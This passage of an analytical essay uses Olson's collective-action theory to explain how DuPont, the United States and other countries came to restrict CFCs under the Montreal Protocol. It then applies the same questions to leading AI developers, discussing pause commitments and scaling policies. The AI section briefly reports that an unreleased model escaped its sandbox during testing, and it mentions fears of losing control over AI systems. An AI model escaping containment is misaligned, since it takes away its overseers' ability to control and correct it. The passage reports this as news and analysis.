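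DuPont committed to a phase-out only in March 1988, six months after governments adopted the treaty. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, had just reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week of the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

### How a ban could pay

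Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed its position largely because it expected to profit. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become cheap bulk chemicals, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. The substitutes would be specialised products that only a few companies could make, since each required difficult chemistry and an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. DuPont expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. They would also cost more to make, but profit margins would probably be higher because there would be less competition.

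Customers could afford the increase because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, but they had no reason to pay it voluntarily. DuPont similarly complained in its 1986 statement that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentive to commercialise substitutes. It thought companies could introduce them in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

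The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, according to Falkner, so the company had little to lose by giving them up but also little to gain, relative to its size, by replacing them. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, quotes the head of DuPont's CFC division speaking of "a billion-pound market" for substitutes, but the remark dates from 1988, when the treaty had already made such a market likely.

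### Why DuPont was not Olson's privileged member

A privileged member, in Olson's sense, gains enough from a collective good to provide some of it alone. DuPont's expected gain was of a different kind. Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of 100 on CFCs, and could make 160 on substitutes if its customers had to switch:

| | Profit on CFCs | Profit on substitutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody restricts CFCs | 100 | 0 | 100 |
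| The company stops alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A treaty makes every producer stop | 0 | 160 | 160 |

If the company stops alone, its customers buy CFCs from its competitors, and it loses 100. It gains 60 only if a rule binds everyone. That gain doesn't depend on how much the company values the ozone layer, since it would make the same profit if CFCs were harmless and governments banned them by mistake. The United States, by contrast, expected to gain from its own cuts because they would prevent skin cancer among Americans.

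Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, offer a better description of DuPont's position. They call a situation "Olsonian" if a regulation benefits many people slightly and imposes heavy costs on a few. The few then organise against it more effectively than the many do for it. In a "Stiglerian" situation, named after the economist George Stigler, the regulated companies themselves benefit, and the costs fall thinly on everyone else. The companies therefore lobby for the regulation, and it tends to last. Oye and Maxwell add that governments can use compensation to give companies in an Olsonian situation similar incentives.

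CFC controls were at first the kind of problem Olson described, because they would protect everyone's health but reduce a few producers' sales. They became more like the kind Stigler described once the largest producers expected to sell substitutes, while millions of buyers of refrigerators and cars would pay slightly more. The change was incomplete, since DuPont still resisted the 50% cut.

DuPont often supported controls that suited its products and opposed those that did not, as we would expect if profit was an important motive. It planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs do, and it lobbied against an early ban on them. In January 1990 it told Congress that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about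 regulation. A year later, after new measurements from the Arctic and further progress on its own substitutes, DuPont urged EPA to speed up the timetable.

DuPont might have been a privileged member of a smaller group, the companies that could make substitutes. A treaty that creates a market for substitutes is a collective good for those companies, and DuPont may have had enough at stake to lobby for one on its own. But for most of the negotiations it lobbied for a weaker treaty than the one governments adopted.

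### Rivals and patents

According to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, DuPont encouraged the new regulations because they raised its rivals' costs. The argument is plausible for small producers, especially in developing countries, which could not afford to develop substitutes. It is less convincing for the large European companies. Britain's ICI expected to start making HFC-134a, the main substitute used in refrigeration, only a few months after DuPont. The French company Atochem bought an American producer of HCFC-22, another important substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the large producers as joint winners.

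The dates contradict the popular story that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patent was about to expire. *Ozone 'depletion' a DuPont manipulation* (2018), a reader's letter in The Nation, claims that the company promoted a scientific fraud in the 1980s to avoid competition from cheaper suppliers, but the science is well established. According to Salem Press, commercial production of the first of these refrigerants began in 1930, and General Motors, DuPont's partner in the business, received a patent on its use in 1935. American patents then lasted 17 years, so this one would have expired in 1952. *The Propellent in Aerosol Products*, written in the mid-1950s by Reed, a DuPont employee, names a competitor, Allied, that was already selling the same class of chemicals. By 1980 DuPont had been competing with other American producers for decades. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe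 that patents had not influenced the decision.

Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, a CFC substitute, in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol. These patents may well have made the market for substitutes more attractive to DuPont.

### Were the substitutes ready?

Edward Parson, the historian of the negotiations, rejects a related belief, that governments could act because DuPont already had substitutes. In a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that any competent chemist could list the plausible candidates soon after 1974. But in 1979 DuPont reported that all of them had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. It repeated this at an EPA workshop in mid-1986, having done no further work.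 Officials and environmental groups interpreted the same facts more hopefully, which Parson thinks helped the negotiations a little. The important technical advances began only in early 1988, and the threat of regulation had prompted the work that led to them.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied that this made the problem look even easier. In a response quoted in *Lost in ozone again* (2011), he argued that if companies could start work in 1986 and have substitutes on the way to market within three years, the task was "technologically trivial". But that speed is clear only in hindsight. A manager in 1986 knew of promising chemicals, but did not know which would prove safe or how much they would cost to make. That September, DuPont estimated that the work would take about five years, and it thought the known candidates would suit only some uses.

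Parson also blames a 1993 article in *International Environmental Affairs* for the rumour that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, which American negotiators then used against Europe. The article relied on interviews with ICI executives. His description fits an article by Sanford Weiner and James Maxwell, who later wrote about DuPont with Briscoe. The 1997 article is more careful. It mentions a breakthrough only as something European producers feared, and describes DuPont's progress as limited. Its argument about profit requires only that DuPont was confident it could develop substitutes at least as well as its competitors.

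### Scientists in Washington and at DuPont

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives most of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, which he calls an epistemic community. It included the chemists Rowland and Molina and the American negotiator Benedick. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, Haas argues that its members persuaded the American government and DuPont, and so changed the situation for other governments and companies.

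If he is right, we should be careful about crediting DuPont with the treaty merely because its shift came first. The same scientific reports could have led the company to change its position in September 1986 and the State Department to adopt its own much stricter goals that November.

DuPont's conduct supports Haas up to a point. Its scientists conducted the 1986 review and recommended the phase-out in 1988. A DuPont witness told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that managers hardly needed to discuss them, because the company had been moving towards substitutes for two years. DuPont had also responded differently to earlier science, organising a lobby against further controls when the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16% loss of ozone. By 1986 CFC use was growing again and the ozone hole had alarmed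 the public, so the company had to weigh both new evidence and a greater risk of regulation, and the two are very hard to separate.

### What a dominant company could not control

Falkner thinks DuPont had more influence after 1987 than before. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they depended on companies to tell them how quickly the world could do without CFCs. Falkner calls this influence "technological power". In early 1988 most producers and users still said that a complete phase-out was impossible. DuPont's announcement that March broke their united front, and the head of the EPA took it as a sign that substitutes could soon be available.

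But DuPont could not make customers buy its products. Electronics manufacturers had insisted they could not do without CFC-113, but then companies such as AT&T found other cleaning methods, or ways to make circuit boards that did not need cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Maxwell and Briscoe say this undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. European aerosol makers also ignored the chemical industry's proposed substitute and switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper.

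Producers kept more influence where they worked closely with their customers, as in refrigeration, but even there they had setbacks. Greenpeace worked with a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German household market. In the United States, Congress taxed the windfall profits that companies would otherwise have made as CFCs became scarce, and limited the use of HCFCs. Falkner concludes that the CFC industry never found a solution in which it could only win.

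### Few producers throughout

The small number of producers cannot explain the timing either, since the industry was about as concentrated in 1980, when it formed a lobby to oppose controls. That lobby shows that a small group can also cooperate to prevent a collective good.

European producers continued to resist after DuPont changed its position. In early 1987 their trade body accepted the idea of a limit, but only one that left room for some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Maxwell and Briscoe see these companies' long-term interests as the same as DuPont's, because they would eventually sell substitutes too. But the European producers had more to lose in the short term. Aerosols accounted for 53% of CFC-11 and CFC-12 use in the European Community in 1986, according to McDonald, and aerosol makers could switch to propellants that CFC producers did not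 control. DuPont had already lost most of its American aerosol sales, and its remaining customers were more likely to need the new chemicals. This difference probably explains why DuPont moved first better than its size does.

Having few producers did help after the treaty. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC producers from around the world set up joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes. This collective action by a small group saved each company from repeating the same tests. The industries that used CFCs were too numerous and varied to coordinate in this way. But the producers started to cooperate only when the treaty had given all of them a reason to want substitutes.

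DuPont, the largest company, was not always the fastest. Hoechst, the biggest German producer, announced in April 1989 that it would stop making CFCs by 1995, when DuPont's target was still 2000. CFCs made up only about 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover, and the company was under pressure from the German parliament and environmental campaigners. It stopped production in 1994, before any other chemical company.

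### If DuPont had not changed its position

The United States would probably have pushed for a treaty even without DuPont's shift in 1986. The lawsuit settlement was already putting pressure on EPA, and the State Department soon asked for much more than DuPont would accept. But the Reagan administration was divided, and a united industry would have strengthened the officials who wanted weaker controls. DuPont's five-year estimate for substitutes made it harder for those officials to argue that the world could not manage without CFCs. If the company had kept saying ten years or more, governments might have settled for a freeze or a smaller cut. The estimate may have helped the negotiators more than DuPont's support, which was only for a limit on emissions.

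The phase-out would probably have come later without DuPont, but not much later. A DuPont vice-president who argued for the March 1988 announcement warned his colleagues that another producer would make one if DuPont did not. An ICI manager said at the time that it had long been clear CFCs would eventually disappear. The evidence of ozone loss would have been the same, and electronics companies would still have had reason to look for other ways to clean circuit boards. ICI was also close behind DuPont in developing HFC-134a. However, Falkner thinks Hoechst was partly following DuPont's example when it accepted a phase-out in December 1988, so Hoechst might have waited longer.

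It is much harder to imagine DuPont giving up CFCs without the prospect of regulation. It had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s and spent $70 million on them, then abandoned the work when the threat of regulation faded. It resumed the research in 1986, when the threat returned, and spent more than $30 million on it in 1988, the first full year after governments agreed on the treaty.

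## Did other countries follow, free ride or act on their own account?

If the United States protected the ozone layer as Olson's largest member provides a good, other countries should have held back once it acted. If the first countries to restrict CFCs formed a critical mass, each country that joined should have made the next more likely to join. If most countries had enough at stake to act without a leader or a critical mass, each should have decided according to its own circumstances, largely regardless of who else had joined.

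Economists call countries' decisions strategic substitutes if action by one makes action by another less worthwhile, and strategic complements if it makes the other's action more worthwhile. Free riding implies substitutes, while a critical mass implies complements, as when the production function is accelerating. But countries may also act together because they have all heard the same news, such as the Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988, or because a leader has coerced them.

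### Early cuts in CFCs

In 1997, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested whether countries were acting separately in their own interest when they cut CFCs in the late 1980s. If countries with similar preferences decided separately how much to cut, their cuts should rise in a straight line with national income. Contributions followed the same pattern in the earlier example of four members with a total wealth of 120, where each gave whatever wealth it had above 24 when all four contributed. Murdoch and Sandler found that the relationship between cuts and income was nearly a straight line, after allowing for differences in how much countries valued the ozone layer. The fit improved when they left out a few unusual countries. They argued that the treaty's first targets were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily.

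Even if they were right, countries could still be free riding, because in such a model each country gives less when it can count on the others. But that would be evidence against the idea that a leader or a treaty made countries do more than they would have chosen to.

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of the emission figures Murdoch and Sandler used were estimates, which overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. The method of estimation also seems to have created the pattern they found. For example, if a statistician knows only a region's total emissions and divides them among its countries in proportion to income, a 20% fall in the total will make each country's estimated cut exactly proportional to its income, even if one country made the whole cut. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, they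 did not support a straight-line relationship.

Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that the estimates came from the World Resources Institute and were the information policymakers had at the time. They also warned that the UNEP figures might include stockpiles, since large producers probably built up stocks of CFCs before converting their factories to make substitutes.

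The point about stockpiles is reasonable, because a country that stores CFCs emits less than its production suggests. The point about information is less convincing. A government may well have relied on rough estimates of what other countries were doing, but the analysis was meant to explain each government's own cuts, and a cut that existed only in the estimates is not evidence of what that government chose.

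Wagner's criticism removes most of the evidence in these data that countries acted out of uncoordinated self-interest, but it does not show that they cooperated. Countries could have acted separately without their data points falling on a straight line, for example if their preferences differed in ways the analysis missed.

### Did each ratification encourage the next?

In a 2003 study, Kurt Beron, James Murdoch and Wim Vijverberg examined countries' decisions on whether to ratify, or formally bind themselves to, the Montreal Protocol. They used a statistical model in which one country's decision could depend on the decisions of others, especially its large trading partners. They rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying, but they also found little influence from large trading partners. On this evidence, countries mostly acted on their own account.

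Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, asked how soon countries ratified. In the model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of joining grows over time. Each new member brings the next ratification forward if its membership benefits other members, but delays it if the benefits go to outsiders instead.

Ratifications of the Montreal Protocol were complements, meaning that ratification by some countries led others to ratify sooner. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on environmental treaties by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), reports that this effect brought ratification forward by an average of 208 days, or 12%. Wagner attributed it mainly to trade, to concern about reputation and relations on other issues, and to fairness. Trade seems to have mattered most.

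This is evidence against free riding, but the effect was not large. If 208 days is 12% of the wait, countries took more than four years on average and would have taken nearly five without one another's influence. In Wagner's model, the rest of the timing depends on how quickly membership became worthwhile for each country. The estimate also relies on the model to separate other countries' influence from news that reached all of them at once.

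The two studies disagree about trade, perhaps because one examined whether countries ratified and the other examined how soon. A study of whether countries ratified can miss an influence on timing. Neither study shows how much countries cut CFCs. A country that used hardly any could ratify while giving up almost nothing, so countries may have followed one another in ratifying without contributing much.

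Yamagata, Yang and Galaskiewicz (2016), in *State power and diffusion processes in the ratification of global environmental treaties*, tested more directly whether countries follow powerful states, using 166 countries' ratification records for eight treaties between 1981 and 2008. For each year, they estimated how a country's chance of ratifying depended on which others had already ratified, including the superpowers, its neighbours, and countries with a similar income, language or religion. They included the Vienna Convention but left out the Montreal Protocol because the two are directly linked.

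Up to 1990, countries were more likely to ratify a treaty if the United States or the Soviet Union had already done so, and the study found no significant difference in this respect between strong and weak countries. After 1990, only weaker countries followed the United States or Russia, and they also followed their neighbours and countries like themselves. Powerful countries ignored these examples or did the opposite.

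The earlier result fits the dominant-state view, but it is based on ratification by either superpower, so it cannot show that countries followed the United States in particular. The later result is harder to reconcile with the idea that treaties need American leadership. The United States stayed out of several environmental treaties, including the Law of the Sea, yet by 2008 at least 80% of countries had ratified six of the eight treaties in the study.

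Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, modelled ratifications of global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020, and allowed countries to leave as well as join. Their simulations illustrate how mechanisms that make joining more worthwhile when other countries join can bring forward an agreement that includes everyone. The Montreal Protocol had several rules that could have had this effect.

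### How the rules changed the choice

The five states in the earlier example can each pay 10 for a cut in pollution worth 6 to every one of them. A treaty could require its members to make the cut and to stop some of their trade with non-members. Both sides would lose 3 from each interrupted trading relationship. The table shows the net result for one state, depending on how many of the others have joined.

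| | No others join | 1 other joins | 2 others join | 3 others join | 4 others join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This state joins | −16 | −7 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| This state stays out | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Without the trade rule, a state always does better by 4 if it holds back. With the rule, a state does better by joining once three others have joined. But an early member is worse off than it would be without the rule, because it loses trade in addition to making its cut. The rule turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the states may all join or all stay out.

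A threshold for entry into force can get states started. Suppose a treaty among five states takes effect only when four have ratified it. The first three risk nothing by ratifying, because they do not have to cut pollution or restrict trade until a fourth joins. The fourth then gets a payoff of 11 if it joins and 0 if it does not. Once the fourth has ratified, the fifth gets 20 by joining and 12 by staying out. All five join, although none is dominant and none would gain by cutting pollution alone.

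The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after at least 11 ratifications, by parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The United States could not meet either condition alone, so even if it ratified early, its obligations would begin only when other large consumers had accepted theirs. The earlier US aerosol ban had offered no such protection against free riding.

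A year after the treaty took effect, its parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. The treaty also provided for bans on products containing the chemicals and, Dugoua (2021) notes, threatened to restrict products made with them. That restriction could have affected a country that exported electronics cleaned with CFC-113, even if none remained in the finished goods. A non-party could still trade if the parties agreed that it was complying with the controls, so the bans penalised free riding rather than simply staying outside the treaty.

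There is some evidence that trade rules like these work. Bellelli and colleagues describe Eric Neumayer's study of six treaties and 175 countries. A country's level of trade helped predict ratification of the three treaties that restricted trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not the other three. They also cite a study of 55 environmental agreements, where agreements with precise targets and a threshold for entry into force attracted more ratifications.

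Trade rules may also help explain why governments kept tightening the ozone treaty. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 agreements and finds that those with provisions restricting economic activity tend to have more amendments. It argues that such provisions strengthen groups that want further commitments and lead businesses in countries outside the agreement to press their governments to join. But governments may be more willing to include strict trade rules when they already expect an agreement to do well, so the comparison does not prove that the rules led to the additional amendments.

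### Paying developing countries to join

The threat of losing trade was weaker against a country that had a large home market and could make its own CFCs. Suppose the fifth state in the example values each cut at only 1, and would lose only 1 from each interrupted trading relationship. If it stays out, the four members' cuts are worth 4 to it and the lost trade costs it 4, so it breaks even. If it joins, the five cuts are worth 5 to it but its own cut costs 10, so it loses 5. It will stay out unless the others pay it more than 5. They would still gain after paying slightly more than that, because its cut is worth 24 to them.

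China and India had a similar reason to hold out. The treaty let developing countries delay the controls for ten years if they used no more than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. China and India together had about two billion people, so this limit would have allowed them about 600 million kilograms a year, or roughly 60% of world use in 1986. They used far less at the time, but growth to that level would have undone much of what other countries achieved.

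Neither China nor India joined the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying with the treaty. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The order of events suggests that the money mattered, although by then the science was also clearer and the market for products containing CFCs was shrinking. A study of 220 treaties and 162 countries, cited by Bellelli and colleagues, found that treaties were more likely to attract ratifications if they offered developing countries financial or technical help.

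*Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries had a fairly strong bargaining position when they negotiated these payments but failed to exploit it. It also considers the ten-year grace period a source of instability, which is plausible. The grace period made it easier to join, but a country that spends the decade building factories and buying equipment that depend on CFCs has more to lose when the controls apply, so it may find it harder to comply.

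Developed countries pay for the fund according to the scale that determines their United Nations dues. The parties capped any one country's share at 25% at first and later at 22%. The United States therefore owed at most $60 million of the first budget, even with the additional money for China and India. This was tiny compared with the $2,202 billion that EPA expected Americans to gain from other countries' participation.

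Other rich countries had to provide about three quarters of the money. This is closer to how NATO members paid for their shared pipelines and depots, by agreed percentages, than to Olson's account of one large member paying for everyone. The largest donor also did not control how the fund spent its money, since developed and developing countries each have seven seats on its executive committee.

### A large and unequal group

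Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *Governing the invisible commons*, examined the ozone case with a theory based on small communities that share fisheries, forests and pastures. They noted that the main CFC producers were few and had similar interests, while the countries were numerous and differed in whether they produced CFCs and could afford substitutes. Theories of group size therefore imply that the companies could organise more easily than the governments, yet the governments reached an agreement.

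Epstein and colleagues then compared the years 1977–88 with 1989–2012. They found leadership in both periods, so the presence of a leader cannot explain the change. Scientific consensus, substitutes for CFCs and what they call proportionality were present only in the second period. Proportionality meant that the countries that had caused most of the damage cut first and paid most of the costs. Inequality among countries became less of an obstacle when the rules took account of it.

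This comparison records only whether leadership was present, so it cannot show that American leadership became much stronger in 1986. Some features of the second period, including the fund and most of the progress on substitutes, resulted from the treaty, so they cannot explain why governments signed it.

Epstein and colleagues also suggest that concentrated production created a group that "could be described as privileged". But they count a group as privileged if a small subset of members would gain by acting together, which is closer to Hardin's efficacious subgroup. The ozone case fits that broader definition well.

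### Cheating on CFC-11

World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty, according to Dugoua. But in 2018, eight years after developing countries were due to phase out CFCs, a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that CFC-11 emissions had been about 25% higher since 2012 than in the preceding decade, although countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The most likely explanation was illegal production of CFC-11 for insulating foam.

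China had joined the treaty and received money from the fund, but this had not been enough to prevent cheating. The cheaters were probably companies saving money on materials, though, and the government had reason to stop them once the evidence was public. It increased inspections and enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

This episode supports Keohane's argument that institutions help states find out what others are doing, although it took about six years here. Nobody had to carry out a threat to stop contributing. Epstein and colleagues had already noted that compliance was high even though the parties had never used the treaty's sanctions. The United States provided some of the monitoring, but scientists needed stations in Asia to find the source.

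### When American commitment varied

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from IGSD, an institute that campaigns for such measures, estimates that the phase-down would avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

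The United States had pressed for the Kigali Amendment but did not ratify it until October 2022, almost four years after it took effect. Other countries went ahead anyway. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries, the decline began in 2023.

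This is good evidence that the treaty could expand before its former leader ratified it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the United States did nothing, because Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring large cuts in HFCs at home. The amendment's restrictions on trade with non-parties do not begin until 2033, so countries that have already joined were not avoiding an immediate loss of trade, though they may have been preparing for a later one.

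American policy weakened again in 2026. The country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. The EPA also gave companies more time to stop using HFCs in commercial refrigeration equipment. Eighteen states, Washington, D.C., and New York City sued over the delay, as reported in SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026).

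*EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a backlash from American manufacturers against the delay. But *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reports that one company, Alta Refrigeration, sued because it thought EPA had not relaxed the rules enough.

Manufacturers that have invested in replacing HFCs may lose sales if their customers can keep using HFCs, much as DuPont needed regulation to create a market for its substitutes. A dominant state's commitment may therefore become harder to reverse once some of its companies profit from it. The courts have also limited the retreat. Kurt reports in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* that the Supreme Court declined in June 2026 to hear a case that sought to curb EPA's power over refrigerants. This left in place a ruling that upheld how the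 agency carries out the 2020 law.

Funding may be a greater problem. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion from the fund for 2027–29. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the parties approved $695 million in November 2026. If that figure is right, it covers 41% to 57% of the estimated need and is 28% less than the $965 million agreed for 2024–26.

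The total does not show which donors held back. If the United States reduces its payments, Olson's model predicts that other donors will replace part of the money, because they still want the good. But if other donors contribute mainly because their partners do, they may cut their payments too. The difference will affect developing countries over the next several years, since most of their HFC reductions are still to come.

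## What one leading AI firm or state could and could not provide

The ozone case raises four questions about any dominant actor: whether it gains enough to act alone, whether its action would be enough to solve the problem, whether it can get others to act, and whether it profits privately from the rule it supports. For the United States in 1987, acting alone was worth far more than it cost, but would only have delayed the damage. DuPont stood to profit only from a rule that also bound its competitors.

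The same questions apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and to the United States, where all three have their headquarters. The collective good is a lower risk of catastrophe, which benefits everyone, including companies that did nothing to reduce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, warned that people could lose control of AI systems or misuse them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Amodei was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its own successors.

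A leading firm or state could help by publishing safety research, holding back from building dangerous systems, or paying to set up shared tests. One large contributor is much more useful for some of these goods than for others.

### Publishing safety research

Published safety research has jointness of supply because a method for detecting deception in a model costs the same to invent whether one company uses it or five do. If the method is worth more to the leading company than it costs, that company will pay for it, and the others can copy it for free. The developers may well be a privileged group for this good.

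Anthropic's strategy depends partly on what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes as a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published methods and copy its responsible practices. The strategy also involves something like Olson's selective incentives. When people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

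A rival that can read about a safety method for free still needs staff time and computing power to use it, and may have to delay its product's release. A rival may also respond to better safety methods by building more powerful systems sooner, which would cancel some of the benefit.

Some safety information also helps competitors build stronger models. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. A leader may therefore publish less than the group needs even when publishing takes almost no money or effort.

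Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic objection that a company that has to stay near the front to influence others also encourages them to go faster, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best company's practices are inadequate. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a leading company can do more to improve others' practices but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

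### When one developer out of five stops

Restraint is harder for one company to provide. As an illustration, suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If one developer stops, the exponent falls to 4 and the chance is still 7.8%. The result also depends on how the others respond:

| | Risk at each developer | Chance of at least one disaster |
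|---|---|---|
| All five continue | 2% at all five | 9.6% |
| One stops and the others do not change | 2% at four | 7.8% |
| One stops and the others take more risks | 2.5% at four | 9.6% |
| Nobody stops, but four become more careful | 2% at one, 1.5% at four | 7.7% |

If the remaining four take over the customers and researchers of the developer that stopped, and each one's risk rises by just half a percentage point, stopping does not reduce the total risk. If the developer continues but persuades each of the others to cut their risk by a quarter, the total falls by about as much as if it had stopped and the others' risk had not changed.

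A developer that stops alone reduces the chance of disaster by 1.8 percentage points, so it gains only if avoiding the disaster is worth more than about 54 times what stopping costs it. If all five stopped, the chance would fall by 9.6 points, and each would gain if avoiding the disaster was worth a little over 10 times the cost. If the value lies between those two figures, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. A company may also have too little at stake to reach the higher figure, because it can lose no more than it is worth, however much the disaster harms everyone else. EPA's estimates for ozone, by contrast, counted the lives of millions of Americans.

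With risks as small and equal as these, restraint adds up in much the same way as cuts in CFCs. It becomes more like a weakest-link good if one developer is much more careless than the rest. Suppose four developers each have a 2% risk and the fifth has a 30% risk, for a total of 35%. The total falls only to 30% if all four careful developers stop, but to 9.6% if the careless one becomes as careful as the others. The leader would then do better to help or press the careless developer than to stop its own work.

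Very high risks have a similar effect. If each of five developers independently had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the first to stop would reduce the total risk only from 97% to 94%, while the last would reduce it from 50% to zero. The production function would be accelerating, so nobody would have much reason to go first.

The example assumes the risks are independent. If all five developers use the same flawed training method, they may cause a disaster in the same circumstances, so one of them stopping would help even less.

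### What the leading developers have promised

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before it had adequate safeguards ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

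The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the latter, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

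Anthropic still makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress if used in research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
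| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | Nothing definite, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic promises least in the bottom row, where the collective action problem is worst. This is consistent with its argument, since a pause in that situation might achieve little. But it means the policy does not solve the problem it describes.

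These commitments may soon matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing from 10 November in which Anthropic determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its promise to use its lead would now apply only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Such evidence will be hard to find, because Amodei had written in September that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry.

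OpenAI has also been willing to slow down temporarily. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later wrote that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But in October Altman told employees that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for others to coordinate, according to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting.

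Anthropic has taken similar steps. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. In Häggström's example of six model generations, the waiting periods would total only 84 days.

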